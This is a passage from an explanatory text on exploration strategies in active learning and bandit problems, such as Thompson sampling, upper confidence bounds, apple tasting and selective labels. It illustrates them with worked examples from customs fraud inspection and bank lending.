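Each group's chance of inspection therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) warn against the common mistake of drawing a simulated outcome instead of a rate. At the port, 20 per cent of simulated pairs would have a fraudulent consignment from B and a clean one from A, but a draw of B's *rate* exceeds a draw of A's only 3 per cent of the time. The difference comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which gives no reason to explore.

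Thompson sampling relies on the whole posterior, not just its standard deviation, and neural networks don't supply a posterior directly. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a neural version that takes the mean from the network's prediction and the variance from how much that prediction changes when the weights change slightly.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither Thompson sampling nor the upper-confidence-bound family comes from dynamic programming, the method behind the optimal recursion. In the forms given here, neither accounts for how many queries remain.

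*Selection by gradient embeddings* is designed for neural networks that receive labels in batches. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call their version BADGE in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*.

1. For each unlabelled case, take the label that the network currently predicts.
2. Pretend that this label is correct, and calculate the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights of its last layer. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the label would change those weights.
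3. Build a batch one case at a time. The chance of adding a case is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.
4. Obtain the labels, retrain the network and repeat.

With two possible labels, the length of the gradient is

√2 × min(p, 1 − p) × length of z

where z is the network's internal description of the case. Cases near 0.5 have long gradients, which tend to lie far from the others, so the method often picks them. The third step adds diversity, since a near-copy of a case already in the batch has a distance close to zero. Ash and colleagues prove that the gradient for the predicted label is never longer than the gradient for any other label, so it gives a cautious estimate of how much the case could change the model.

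This method doesn't use a separate error estimate, but it assumes that p and z are meaningful. Ash and colleagues found that choosing for diversity alone was often worse than choosing at random on complex data when the network's architecture did not suit the task. To adapt the method to customs, Kim and colleagues also weighted the gradients by predicted revenue.

### Four groups, several answers

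| Group | Estimated rate | Distance from 0.5 | Epsilon-greedy share (ε = 0.1) | Upper bound (z = 2) | Thompson share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 92.5% | 0.70 | 86% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.5% | 0.54 | 3% |
| C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 11% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 0% |

Greedy selection takes A. Uncertainty sampling takes B, which gives up 0.10 expected finds per inspection for labels that teach the port almost nothing.

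With the upper bound set at two standard deviations, the rule chooses C first. If the first consignment from C is clean, C's bound drops to about 0.64 and the port moves to A. If A keeps yielding 60 per cent, its bound shrinks to the same level after about 540 more inspections, and the port returns to C. With z below about 1.67, the rule starts with A instead.

Under Thompson sampling, a draw for C exceeds a draw for A about 11 per cent of the time, using a normal approximation. The estimates for A and C differ by 0.25, and the standard deviation of the difference between two draws is √(0.05² + 0.20²) = 0.206. The approximation is rough, since it gives C a 4 per cent chance of a negative fraud rate. With a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, a draw for C exceeds a draw for A about 13 per cent of the time.

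Epsilon-greedy selection loses about 2.1 finds per 100 inspections compared with always choosing A, and more than half of that loss comes from opening consignments in D. Russo and colleagues criticise the rule for continuing to try hopeless options in this way. Thompson sampling initially loses about 3 finds per 100, but nearly all of that loss comes from collecting labels in C.

The gradient-embedding method is harder to compare because it builds a list. If all consignments within a group look the same to the network, a list of four contains one from each group, including D. That may suit a model that has to classify every kind of goods, but it wastes a quarter of the port's list on D.

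Whether to inspect C at all still depends on the remaining budget. If the port could learn the exact rates of A and C, it would gain only about 0.011 finds per later inspection on average, because C is probably worse than A. Inspecting C once gives up 0.25 expected finds, so at least 23 inspections must follow to make up the loss. In practice many more are needed, because one label gives much less information than the exact rates would. If the port chose by upper bound, it would inspect C even with the last inspection of the year.

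### When positives are rare

When every predicted probability is below 0.5, choosing the most likely positives is the same as choosing the most uncertain cases, because the highest probability is also the closest to 0.5. In a batch where the highest predicted probability of fraud is 0.30, uncertainty sampling and greedy selection both start with that case and continue down the same list.

An office in this position that spends part of its budget on uncertainty sampling therefore only extends its greedy list. A rule that uses epistemic uncertainty can still choose differently. Suppose familiar goods have a rate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and new goods have a rate of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Uncertainty sampling selects the familiar goods, but ranking by an upper bound of two standard deviations above the rate selects the new goods, because their bound is 0.42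 and the familiar goods' bound is 0.34.

The coincidence depends on scores matching real frequencies, and those from fraud models often don't. Developers commonly train these models on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine cases so that they don't learn to call everything genuine. A score of 0.5 then means that a case looks as much like the fraudulent cases as the genuine ones, before accounting for how rare fraud is.

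*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* shows how large the difference can be. In its data, fraudulent cards made up 0.13 per cent of all cards, 0.35 per cent of those with scores between 0.49 and 0.51, 23 per cent of those above 0.95 and 62 per cent of those above 0.99. Uncertainty sampling on these raw scores would find about one fraud in every 285 queries. If the office first converted the scores into actual fraud rates, the cases with converted scores near 0.5 would be among those with the highest raw scores, and the two lists would be close again.

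The same study compared rules on 12 million card transactions over 60 days, with 100 queries a day. When five of the 100 went to exploration, neither uncertainty sampling nor random choice beat querying the highest-risk transactions, and random choice did significantly worse.

Each day the researchers added 1,000 random unexamined transactions to the training data and labelled them all genuine, which required no extra queries. Only about 0.2 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so about two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. Adding these transactions raised the share of frauds among the top 100 by 5.84 per cent.

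### The price of information

None of these rules directly compares what a query costs with what it reveals. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that does. It calculates two quantities for each option:

- Δ, the yield that the office expects to lose by taking this option instead of the truly best one
- g, the number of bits by which the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about *which option is best*

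*Information-directed sampling* then chooses the shares of each option that minimise

Δ² / g

with Δ and g averaged over those shares. This is a price for information, measured in squared lost yield per bit.

With only groups A and C, again under the normal approximation, an inspection of A has an expected loss of 0.011, because C might be better, and reveals about 0.0002 bits. An inspection of C has an expected loss of 0.26 and reveals about 0.04 bits. The squared expected loss per bit is about 0.8 for A alone and 1.6 for C alone, but it falls to 0.25 when about 4 per cent of inspections go to C and the rest to A. Because the loss is squared, giving C a small regular share of inspections loses much less per bit on this measure than spending a whole week on it.

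Information-directed sampling can also choose an option that is certain not to be the best. Russo and Van Roy give an example with K options, where one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An extra option never pays more than half, but the exact amount reveals which of the K is the good one. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling never take the extra option, because it cannot be the best. They try the others one by one, which with 20 options means 9.5 failures on average. Information-directed sampling takes the extra option once and then chooses the good one. A customs equivalent might be a low-value consignment whose papers would show which of 20 importers uses a forged certificate.

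In *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery*, Xu, Shim and colleagues (2022) adapt the rule to pools in which each item can be labelled only once. They change g to measure information about which of the remaining items belong in the best possible list. In searches for workable chemical reaction conditions, their method found about 20 per cent more than random choice and simple rules adapted from bandit problems. They also prove that no rule can do well when the items are unrelated and the pool size is at least about the square of the number of queries, because regret then grows in proportion to the number of queries.

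The price is only as reliable as the posterior used to calculate Δ and g, both of which can take a lot of computation when there are many options.

### Mixing rules by the frauds they find

An office that cannot tell which rule suits its data can run several and favour those that find frauds. Marfaing and Garcia do this with a method called CAFDA, which combines five rules: greedy selection with a model trained only once, greedy selection with retraining, random choice, and two rules that predict how much a label would improve the model.

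1. Give each rule the same weight, with the weights summing to one.
2. Pick a rule at random in proportion to its weight, and query the case it selects.
3. If the case is fraudulent, multiply the rule's weight by 1.2, up to a maximum of 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 0.8, down to a minimum of 0.001.
4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, add the label to the training data and repeat.

The minimum keeps every rule available in case it becomes useful later. The method doesn't need error estimates because it evaluates each rule by what that rule finds.

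Its weakness is how it assigns credit. Suppose random choice finds a new type of fraud, and the retrained model then finds 50 more like it. The greedy rule gets credit for all 50, although the random query made them possible. The multipliers also set a high threshold, because before rescaling, a rule gains weight over time only if more than 55 per cent of its queries find fraud.

Marfaing and Garcia tested the method on three public datasets in which between 0.17 and 7.2 per cent of cases were anomalies, starting with labels for 1 per cent of each. CAFDA and the two greedy rules found the most anomalies, in similar numbers. Retraining gave a slight advantage on the card-fraud data. In another test, each active-learning rule chose the first 100 queries before greedy selection took over. This found fewer frauds in those 100 queries than greedy selection would have, and the shortfall lasted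 until all the frauds had been found.

These results favour greedy selection, but exploration had little chance to help on these datasets. A model that never learned from any query did almost as well as one that retrained after each, so the labels had little value as training data.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2026 disagree on whether it pays to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, created images with a generative model that gives the exact probability of each label. This let them split a classifier's expected error exactly:

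expected error = average entropy of the true probabilities + average gap between the true and predicted probabilities

The error here is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Its first term is aleatoric uncertainty, and its second, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is epistemic uncertainty. Choosing images by epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by the entropy of the model's predictions, and it needed 47.8 per cent fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy.

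In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so epistemic uncertainty has to be estimated. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that do this on two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary neural network with margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the points with the smallest gap between the two most likely labels. Most did not beat the same network with random queries. Total uncertainty, the sum of both kinds, consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty alone.

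On a set of small photographs, ensembles of networks did better than a single network. Most of this advantage came from their better predictions, since ensembles that chose queries at random matched a single network that used margin sampling.

The two sets of results are compatible if the estimates are the problem. Hofman and colleagues suggest this, noting that a selection rule cannot be better than the estimate it uses. They also suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels help a classifier most. This second explanation applies less well to customs, where the cut-off for inspection may be far from 0.5.

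*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) supports choosing a measure of uncertainty that fits the decision. In its tests, active learning gained most from a measure of how much plausible models disagreed about the predicted label. Broader measures also counted disagreement about the exact probability, even when all the models predicted the same label. By the same reasoning, a port should look for consignments that some plausible models would put in the week's top 100 and others would leave out.

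These three studies measured accuracy. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, measured regret over a limited number of choices. Their rule tries each option once and then always takes the one with the highest score:

score = (S + α) / (N + β)

S is the number of successes and N is the number of trials. The rule is greedy except for the constants α and β, which act as imaginary successes and trials and are set so that an option with few trials looks at least as good as the best one.

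If α and β are both 5, group C at the port scores 0.69 and group A scores 0.62, so the officers inspect C. Two clean consignments lower C's score to 0.57, and the officers return to A. They may never try C again, even if its true rate is higher. Zhou and colleagues accept this risk deliberately. Larger constants exponentially reduce the chance of settling on the wrong option, but they also lead to more inspections of poor options before the rule stops choosing them. Since the budget is limited, removing the risk entirely would lose more than it gained.

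With suitable constants, the rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling across a wide range of simulated problems. In those problems, each option had a fixed success rate and trying one gave no information about the others, so the tests did not cover changing success rates or importers who ship several kinds of goods.

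## What is never learned about rejected cases

Every rule described so far learns only from the cases that the office chose to examine. In lending, this one-sided feedback hides one kind of error. If a bank grants a loan that it should have refused, the borrower defaults and the bank finds out, but a good applicant whom it refused leaves no repayment record. False positives therefore correct themselves as labels come in, and false negatives do not. (A positive here is an applicant who would repay.)

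Researchers also say that such data has *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives examples from courts and hospitals. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only by releasing the defendant, and a clinic learns the diagnosis only of patients it tests. In customs, opening a clean container counts as a wasted inspection, but fraud in a container that officers let through goes unrecorded.

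Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, give the lending version simple payoffs. The lender gains 1 from a loan that the borrower repays, loses 1 on a default and gets 0 from a refusal. It should therefore lend to anyone whose chance p of repaying is at least one half. The regret for one applicant is

max(0, 2p − 1) − a × (2p − 1)

where a is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. Refusing an applicant with p = 0.7 costs 0.4, and lending to one with p = 0.4 costs 0.2.

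*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that one-sided feedback differs from an ordinary bandit problem, in which the chooser sees the loss from the action it took. A lender that approves an applicant learns whether approving was right and whether refusing would have been. If it refuses, it learns neither, even though it still incurs a loss when refusing was a mistake.

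### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose 100 students and 100 contractors apply to a bank for loans each month, and 70 per cent of the students and 40 per cent of the contractors would repay. The bank has records of ten old loans to each group, which happen to be misleading: four students repaid and seven contractors did. (Samples at least this misleading occur about one time in 20 for either group.) The bank's model scores each group by the share of its loans repaid so far, and the bank lends if the score is at least 0.5. For simplicity, all loans come due within the month.

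| Month | Student score | Regret on students | Contractor score | Regret on contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.70 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.43 | 0 |

In the first month the bank lends to all the contractors, and 60 of them default. Retraining lowers their score to 47/110, or 0.43, and the bank stops lending to them. The student score stays at 4/10 after each retraining because the bank has no new student loans to add. Both scores were initially off by 0.3, but after three months the bank has lost 20 on contractors and 120 on students.

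The bank would have trouble using its own accounts to notice that it was wrong about students. From the second month it lends to neither group, so it makes no new bad loans, and its figures don't cover the students it refused. About five student loans would, on average, bring their score up to 0.5. By the bank's current estimate, those loans would cost it one unit in total. A bank that selects greedily never makes them. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) proves that greedy retraining can miss the best rule even after a random starting sample.

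### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a formal version of the problem. A learner (any decision procedure) sees T apples one at a time and predicts whether each is good. It tastes the apples it predicts are good and throws the rest away, so it never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one each count as one mistake. The paper's bounds on the number of mistakes hold even if an adversary chooses the apples. In the basic version, some rule from a known class labels every apple correctly, and the learner has to work out which rule it is.

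The original solution is to taste some apples that look bad. It starts from a learner designed for full feedback, which makes at most M₊ false positives and M₋ false negatives when it sees every label. The converted learner tastes every apple that the original one predicts to be good, and tastes the others with a small probability. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the resulting bound:

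expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistake. If the learner tastes apples that look bad with probability q, it wastes at most qT tastings on average. Each false belief that some apples are bad lasts until the learner tastes a good one, after discarding about 1/q good apples, so M₋ such beliefs lead to about M₋/q discarded. The sum is smallest when q = √(M₋/T). With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2 per cent of the apples that look bad, and it makes at most about 200 mistakes of each kind on average. With 40,000 apples, the share falls to 1 per cent and the limit on total mistakes doubles from 400 to 800.

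Raman and colleagues prove that, as T grows, the unavoidable number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class of rules. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, use three simple classes to show what changes if the learner sees the whole pool of n apples at the start and decides the order.

| What the learner knows in advance | Adversary picks the order | Learner picks the order |
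|---|---|---|
| All kinds of apple are good except one | at most 1 mistake | at most 1 mistake |
| Only one kind is good, out of unlimited kinds | about √T | about √n |
| Apples above some unknown size are good | proportional to T | at most 1 mistake |

For the first class, the learner tastes every apple until it meets the bad kind. For the second, with 100 kinds and 100 apples of each, trying one apple of every kind wastes about 100 tastings, while skipping a kind risks throwing away 100 good apples. Choosing the order of the apples doesn't remove this dilemma. Devale and colleagues prove that with d kinds and d apples of each, at most one kind being good, every learner can be forced to make at least 2d²/(3d + 1) mistakes on average, which is about 66 when d is 100.

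The third class resembles a credit-score cut-off. An adversary can choose each new apple to fall between the largest one known to be bad and the smallest one known to be good, so the learner can never be sure of its prediction. A learner that picks the order can start with the largest apple and work down, stopping at the first bad one. This greedy selection makes at most one mistake here.

Devale and colleagues find a fourth pattern, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of n.

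1. List the rules that fit all the labels so far.
2. Drop any rule under which only a few of the remaining apples are good. If one of these is the true rule, discarding everything left will cost little.
3. Taste the apple that the largest share of the surviving rules call good.
4. Remove the rules that its label contradicts, and repeat. When no rules survive, discard the remaining apples.

Their practical example is hiring, where a company can read all the applications before deciding whom to interview first. Customs officials can do the same with a weekly batch of declarations, at least within the batch. A lender that must answer each applicant the same day is closer to the older version.

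Most earlier methods, including the original conversion, relied on randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that when some rule is always right, a deterministic learner can learn any class that a randomised one can. Its bound on mistakes grows like √(T log T), so removing the randomness raises the bound by a factor of √(log T). An agency that has to give identical applicants the same answer might accept this weaker guarantee.

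All of these results assume that some rule fits perfectly. With noisy labels even the best rule makes mistakes, so the bounds cover only the learner's additional ones. Raman and colleagues put the number of these between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T), where T is the number of apples and L is the number of mistakes that an adversary could force with full feedback and no noise. Their learner gives each candidate rule a weight and tastes an apple with a probability based on the weighted vote, but never below a fixed minimum. After each tasting it reduces the weight of the rules that were wrong, by more if the tasting was unlikely. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 apples, the minimum probability is about 1.9 per cent, and on average the learner makes at most about 790 more mistakes than the best rule.

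### When the cases are not adversarial

A bound that holds against any sequence may require more exploration than an ordinary lender needs, because loan applicants don't deliberately fall where the model is most uncertain. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, instead assume that a logistic model with fixed but unknown weights links each item's features to its chance of being faulty or fraudulent, and they measure regret averaged over a prior for those weights.

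Their version also allows the two kinds of error to have different costs. If checking a genuine card transaction costs 1, checking a fraudulent one costs c and missing a fraud costs m, then checking is worthwhile when

probability of fraud > 1 / (1 + m − c)

With c = 1 and m = 20, the cut-off is 5 per cent. A bound on the number of mistakes would weight a missed fraud and an unnecessary check equally.

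Grant and Leslie prove that the regret of Thompson sampling in this model grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features. An earlier bound for an upper-confidence rule was larger by a factor of about d^1.5, which is about 32 for ten features. They note that upper-confidence rules can be too cautious in practice and become competitive only when T is very large. In their simulations, approximate versions of Thompson sampling and of information-directed sampling did better than the existing methods.

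Pacchiano and colleagues also cite a 2007 spam-filtering study by D. Sculley in which the original conversion did worse than plain greedy selection on real data. Apple tasting sets no limit on how many apples the learner may taste. The theory explains why a rejected group may need a few deliberate trials, but its tasting rates are not a recommendation for how many of a port's 100 inspections to use for such trials.

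### Pseudo-label optimism

A lender that approves applicants at random to see whether they repay lends as much to hopeless applicants as to promising ones. Upper confidence bounds avoid this but need an estimate of the model's error, which neural networks don't supply directly. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the need for that estimate with *pseudo-label optimism*, or PLOT, in which the lender checks whether the model would approve an applicant if its training data already recorded that applicant as having repaid.

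1. Accept the whole first batch, and train a base model on the true labels.
2. When a new batch arrives, find the applicants whom the base model would refuse. Select some of them at random.
3. Add the selected applicants to a copy of the training data, each with a made-up positive label.
4. Train a second, optimistic model on that copy.
5. Accept the applicants whom the optimistic model scores at 0.5 or more.
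6. Throw away the made-up labels, add the true labels of the accepted applicants and repeat.

Suppose that in month 2 the bank with students and contractors adds five applicants from each group to the copy, all labeled as having repaid. The students' score rises from 4/10 to 9/15, or 0.60, and the bank approves them. The contractors' score rises only from 47/110 to 52/115, or 0.45, so the bank still refuses them. The five made-up labels matter less for contractors because the bank has more real evidence about them. If the optimism about students had been wrong, their defaults would have entered the data and lowered their score again.

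Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the regret of a version of PLOT grows only logarithmically with time. Applicants must come independently from one fixed distribution, similar applicants must have similar chances of repaying, and no applicant's chance may be too close to one half. Whoever runs the method must also know how far from one half the chances stay, in order to set the weight of the made-up labels and the distance within which old cases count as similar.

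The experiments used a simpler version of PLOT that weighted each made-up label like a real one and included all past cases. Each run had 2,000 steps of 32 cases, drawn from census records (is this person's income above $50,000?), bank marketing calls or images of digits. Regret was measured against a model trained on the whole dataset. PLOT was competitive with the other methods on all three datasets and had the lowest regret on the digits. Its results varied less between runs than those of greedy selection or NeuralUCB, an upper-confidence method for neural networks. Among cases that the base model would have refused, the optimistic model was three to five times as likely to accept a truly positive case as a truly negative one.

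The comparison used a version of epsilon-greedy selection whose share of random choices fell to 0.1 per cent by the end. The researchers call this an unfair advantage for epsilon-greedy, whose regret was otherwise too high to fit on the plots.

These tests averaged only five runs with one way of sampling the data. Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023), a team that includes several of PLOT's inventors, repeated the comparison in *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* with five sampling methods and five runs of each. On the digits and on a set of credit-card defaults, PLOT only tied with NeuralUCB on average. The team blames PLOT's high rate of false acceptances, especially early on, which they attribute to its picking candidates for a made-up label at random.

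The replacement, AdOpt, chooses the candidates with a second classifier, which uses a description of applicants that hides, as far as possible, whether they resemble the people accepted in the past. On the census data, where 24 per cent of cases were positive, the two classifiers had these average results.

| | Greedy classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true positives found | 59% | 83% |
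| Share of acceptances that were correct | 78% | 31% |
| Share of all cases accepted | 18% | 66% |

A bank that followed the second classifier directly would lend to two-thirds of applicants and lose money on most of them. AdOpt uses it only to select candidates, and the pseudo-label step then makes the decision. This combination had significantly lower regret than PLOT on all four datasets tested, which also included home-equity credit applications.

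### Why reweighting old data is not enough

A lender might prefer to correct its existing data instead of making risky loans. If it knows the probability e that it accepted each kind of applicant, it can weight each resulting label by 1/e. If the bank had approved one student in 20 by lottery, each student loan would count as 20 applicants, and the weighted data would on average match the whole student population. Tax agencies can use known audit probabilities in the same way.

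Reweighting fails if some kind of applicant had no chance of acceptance. The bank has no recent loans to students, and giving contractors more weight provides no information about students. This is the normal situation under a fixed cut-off, because the probability of acceptance, e, is 1 for everyone above it and 0 for everyone below it. All the available labels then get a weight of 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

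Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on accepted applicants can go badly wrong even with a fixed population. In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth have the feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θx)), where θ is zero or more. With all the labels, the best fit is θ = 0, which gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the lender accepts them all. Once θ is above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go. At θ = 5, the model gives the other 90 per cent of applicants less than a 1 per cent chance of repaying.

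The researchers also simulated lending over 400 rounds of retraining, with credit scores that changed in response to the model. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines reweighting with predictions for the missing labels, diverged and produced very high losses. The researchers suggest that the cut-off violated the estimator's assumptions. Adding data from earlier versions of the model hardly helped either.

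*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) reweights only where labels exist. The method puts applicants who resemble enough past cases into one region, where it reweights to correct for over-represented types and follows the model. The rest go into a second region, where it explores. As labels accumulate, types of applicant move from the second region to the first and do not move back.

Giving every case some chance of being selected may reduce performance only slightly. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated debt collection with a million borrowers per run. Raising the share of decisions made at random from 0 to 8 per cent lowered the average score per decision by about half a per cent. The score is not the same as cash, and the study did not measure how exploration affects the full amount collected.

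### Training without the missing labels

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage when a lender keeps its cut-off. Their method uses the actual repayment outcomes of accepted applicants and a range of possible repayment rates for the others. Suppose applicants at one point on the credit scale repay 60 per cent of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance. A refused applicant one unit away then has a repayment chance between 45 and 75 per cent. Training minimises an upper bound on the loss over these ranges, which narrow as the lender accepts new kinds of applicants.

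In the lending simulation, the average width of these ranges fell to about 0.08. The method came closer than any competing method to the model that full labels would have produced. The final loss was the same to three decimal places even when the assumed rate of change was 50 per cent too high or too low.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a refusal can keep an applicant's record from changing. In its simulation, credit scores run from 1 to 10, rise by one after a repayment, fall by one after a default and stay the same after a refusal. A creditworthy person with a low score therefore cannot improve it without getting a loan. Creditworthy applicants in different groups got loans at different rates, and the study's method, SELLF, reduced that gap to 0.05, the same as a method given every label.

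The ranges in Valdrighi and colleagues' method still depend on knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. A lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn this from accepted applicants alone, because the rate might change abruptly just below the cut-off. The researchers estimated this limit from a small group of applicants whom the lender had accepted at random.

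## When greedy selection stops learning

The bank that refuses every student gets no labels for students. Greedy selection can also stop learning while labels keep arriving. New labels may then carry no information about the options the office neglects, its estimates may settle on wrong values, and its yield may stay below what it could have earned, though any of these can happen without the others.

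A port that selects greedily spends every inspection on footwear, where 20 per cent of consignments are fraudulent, because it estimates the rate for solar panels at 17 per cent. Inspecting footwear reveals nothing about panels, so that estimate never changes. The port's loss depends on the true rate for panels.

| True rate for panels | Port's estimate | Finds lost per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|
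| 35% | 17%, too low | 15 |
| 17% | 17%, right by luck | 0 |
| 10% | 17%, too high | 0 |

If the true rate for panels is 10 per cent, the port never corrects its estimate but loses nothing, because it would choose footwear even with the right figure. The port cannot tell from its own records which row of the table applies, because its footwear results would look the same in all three.

### Decoys

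Slivkins, Xu and Zuo study the costly kind of stall in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025). In their basic model, an office chooses repeatedly among K options and has a finite list of possible sets of rates, one of which is true. After some initial labels, it repeatedly uses least squares to find the set that best fits all the data so far, then takes the option that pays most under that set.

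A *decoy* is another set of rates on the list whose best option is truly inferior but pays exactly what the decoy predicts. If f* is the true set of rates, with best option a*, and f′ is a decoy, with best option a′, then

f′(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*)

An office that believes the decoy keeps choosing a′, and the results keep matching its expectations.

The earlier example, with a known group at 0.30 and a new group at either 0.50 or 0.10, contains a decoy. If the new group's true rate is 0.50, the decoy is the false pair of rates, 0.30 and 0.10. This pair makes the known group look best, and it gives the correct rate for that group.

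Suppose the office starts by inspecting one consignment from each group. With probability 0.5, the consignment from the new group is clean. The squared error for that label is 0.5² = 0.25 under the true rate and 0.1² = 0.01 under the false one, so the office adopts the false pair and inspects only the known group from then on. Both pairs give the known group a rate of 0.30, so another 10,000 inspections there would add the same error to each, and the false pair would still fit better. The office loses 0.2 finds on average with every later inspection, or 200 over 1,000 inspections.

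Even if the first consignment from the new group is fraudulent, the office can still abandon that group. It stays only while at least 30 per cent of the group's consignments so far have been fraudulent. Three clean ones straight after the first bring the share down to a quarter, and the office leaves for good. Counting every such run of bad luck, the office gets stuck with the known group about 60 per cent of the time.

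Now suppose the office has no fixed candidates for either rate but knows that the two rates add up to 0.8, perhaps from a survey that found an average fraud rate of 40 per cent across two equally large groups. The first consignment from the second group is again clean and the first from the other group is fraudulent, so the office starts with the wrong group. If the next three consignments from the wrong group are clean, the best fit to all five labels is 0.36 for that group and 0.44 for the second, and the office switches. Even with a longer run of bad luck, the wrong group's results would eventually average 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the second group.

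Slivkins and colleagues call this property *self-identifiability*. An inferior option is self-identifiable if knowing its exact rate is enough to show that it is inferior. This requires every set of rates on the list with this option's true rate to give some other option a higher rate. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior options are, which is the same as having no decoy.

### What the theorem proves

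The theorem uses a gap Γ, the smallest non-zero difference between an option's rate under one particular set and its rate under any other set on the list. The theorem has two parts.

- **No decoy.** Whatever the initial data, the expected regret of greedy selection after t choices is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t). Here T₀ is the number of initial labels, Γ is the gap for the true rates, and O(log t) means at most a constant times log t.
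- **A decoy exists.** If the office starts with one label for each option, there is some probability p above zero that it chooses the decoy's option every time from then on. Expected regret is then at least p × (f*(a*) − f*(a′)) × (t − T₀), so it grows in proportion to the number of choices.

In the example with 0.30 and 0.50, p is at least 0.5 and the difference in rates is 0.2, so the expected loss is at least 100 finds per 1,000 later inspections.

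To prove the first part, suppose the office keeps choosing an inferior option. After enough labels, their average is very likely within Γ/2 of the option's true rate. Any set of rates that is wrong about this option then fits the data worse than the true set, so the office must be using a set that is right about it. With no decoy, every such set gives some other option a higher rate, so the office drops the inferior one.

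The proof of the second part needs two unlucky events, which together keep the office on the decoy's option permanently. The initial labels for all the other options must look as the decoy predicts, and the running average for the decoy's option must stay close to its true rate forever. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern labels from different options.

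Slivkins and colleagues assume payoffs with normally distributed noise. They note that the first part of the theorem also holds for a wide class of other noise, including yes-or-no labels. They extend the second part only to payoffs spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the fraud example, which relies on its own arithmetic.

The theorem guarantees only that the chance of trapping, p, is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), which may be tiny. Γ is now the gap for the decoy. In the example K is 2 and Γ is 0.4, so K/Γ² is 12.5. If the unspecified constant were 1, the guaranteed chance would be about four in a million, although the actual chance is about 60 per cent. The theorem shows that a permanent stall is possible, but an office needs to calculate or simulate its own problem to find out how likely a stall is.

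The result also depends on the initial data. "Failure" here means that regret grows in proportion to time for *some* starting data, and the proof uses a single label per option. If the office in the example began with 20 inspections of the new group, the chance of starting on the wrong side would fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. The decoy would still be on the list, but it is much less likely to mislead an agency with years of records on every kind of case than one with a single label for each.

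### How common decoys are

Sharing one model across all options does not necessarily remove decoys. Suppose each option has two settings, a₁ and a₂, each either 1 or −1, and pays w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ on average. The true weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so the best option is (1, 1), which pays 0.8. The option (1, −1) pays 0.4. Weights of 0.3 and −0.1 also predict 0.4 for (1, −1), but they predict only 0.2 for (1, 1), which would make (1, −1) the best option. An office that has settled on (1, −1) sees nothing that contradicts these weights.

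Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every problem of this linear kind has a decoy. The same is true if the payoff is a polynomial in a single number, or if the office knows only that similar options have similar rates. In the last case, a decoy can keep the true rate for the option in use and give every other option a lower rate, which falls with distance from that option. The office cannot rule out this decoy without trying another option.

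When each case has its own features, a decoy must correctly predict the payoff of the choices it recommends for every kind of case. This condition is harder to meet, and a linear model may have no decoys if the cases are diverse enough. Under one-sided feedback, however, part of the condition is met automatically, because refusing an applicant earns zero whatever their chance of repaying. In the lending example, a model that gives both students and contractors a 40 per cent chance of repaying recommends refusing everyone, and it correctly predicts that this will earn nothing. The model is a decoy because lending to students would be profitable, and the bank that turned away every student ended up following it.

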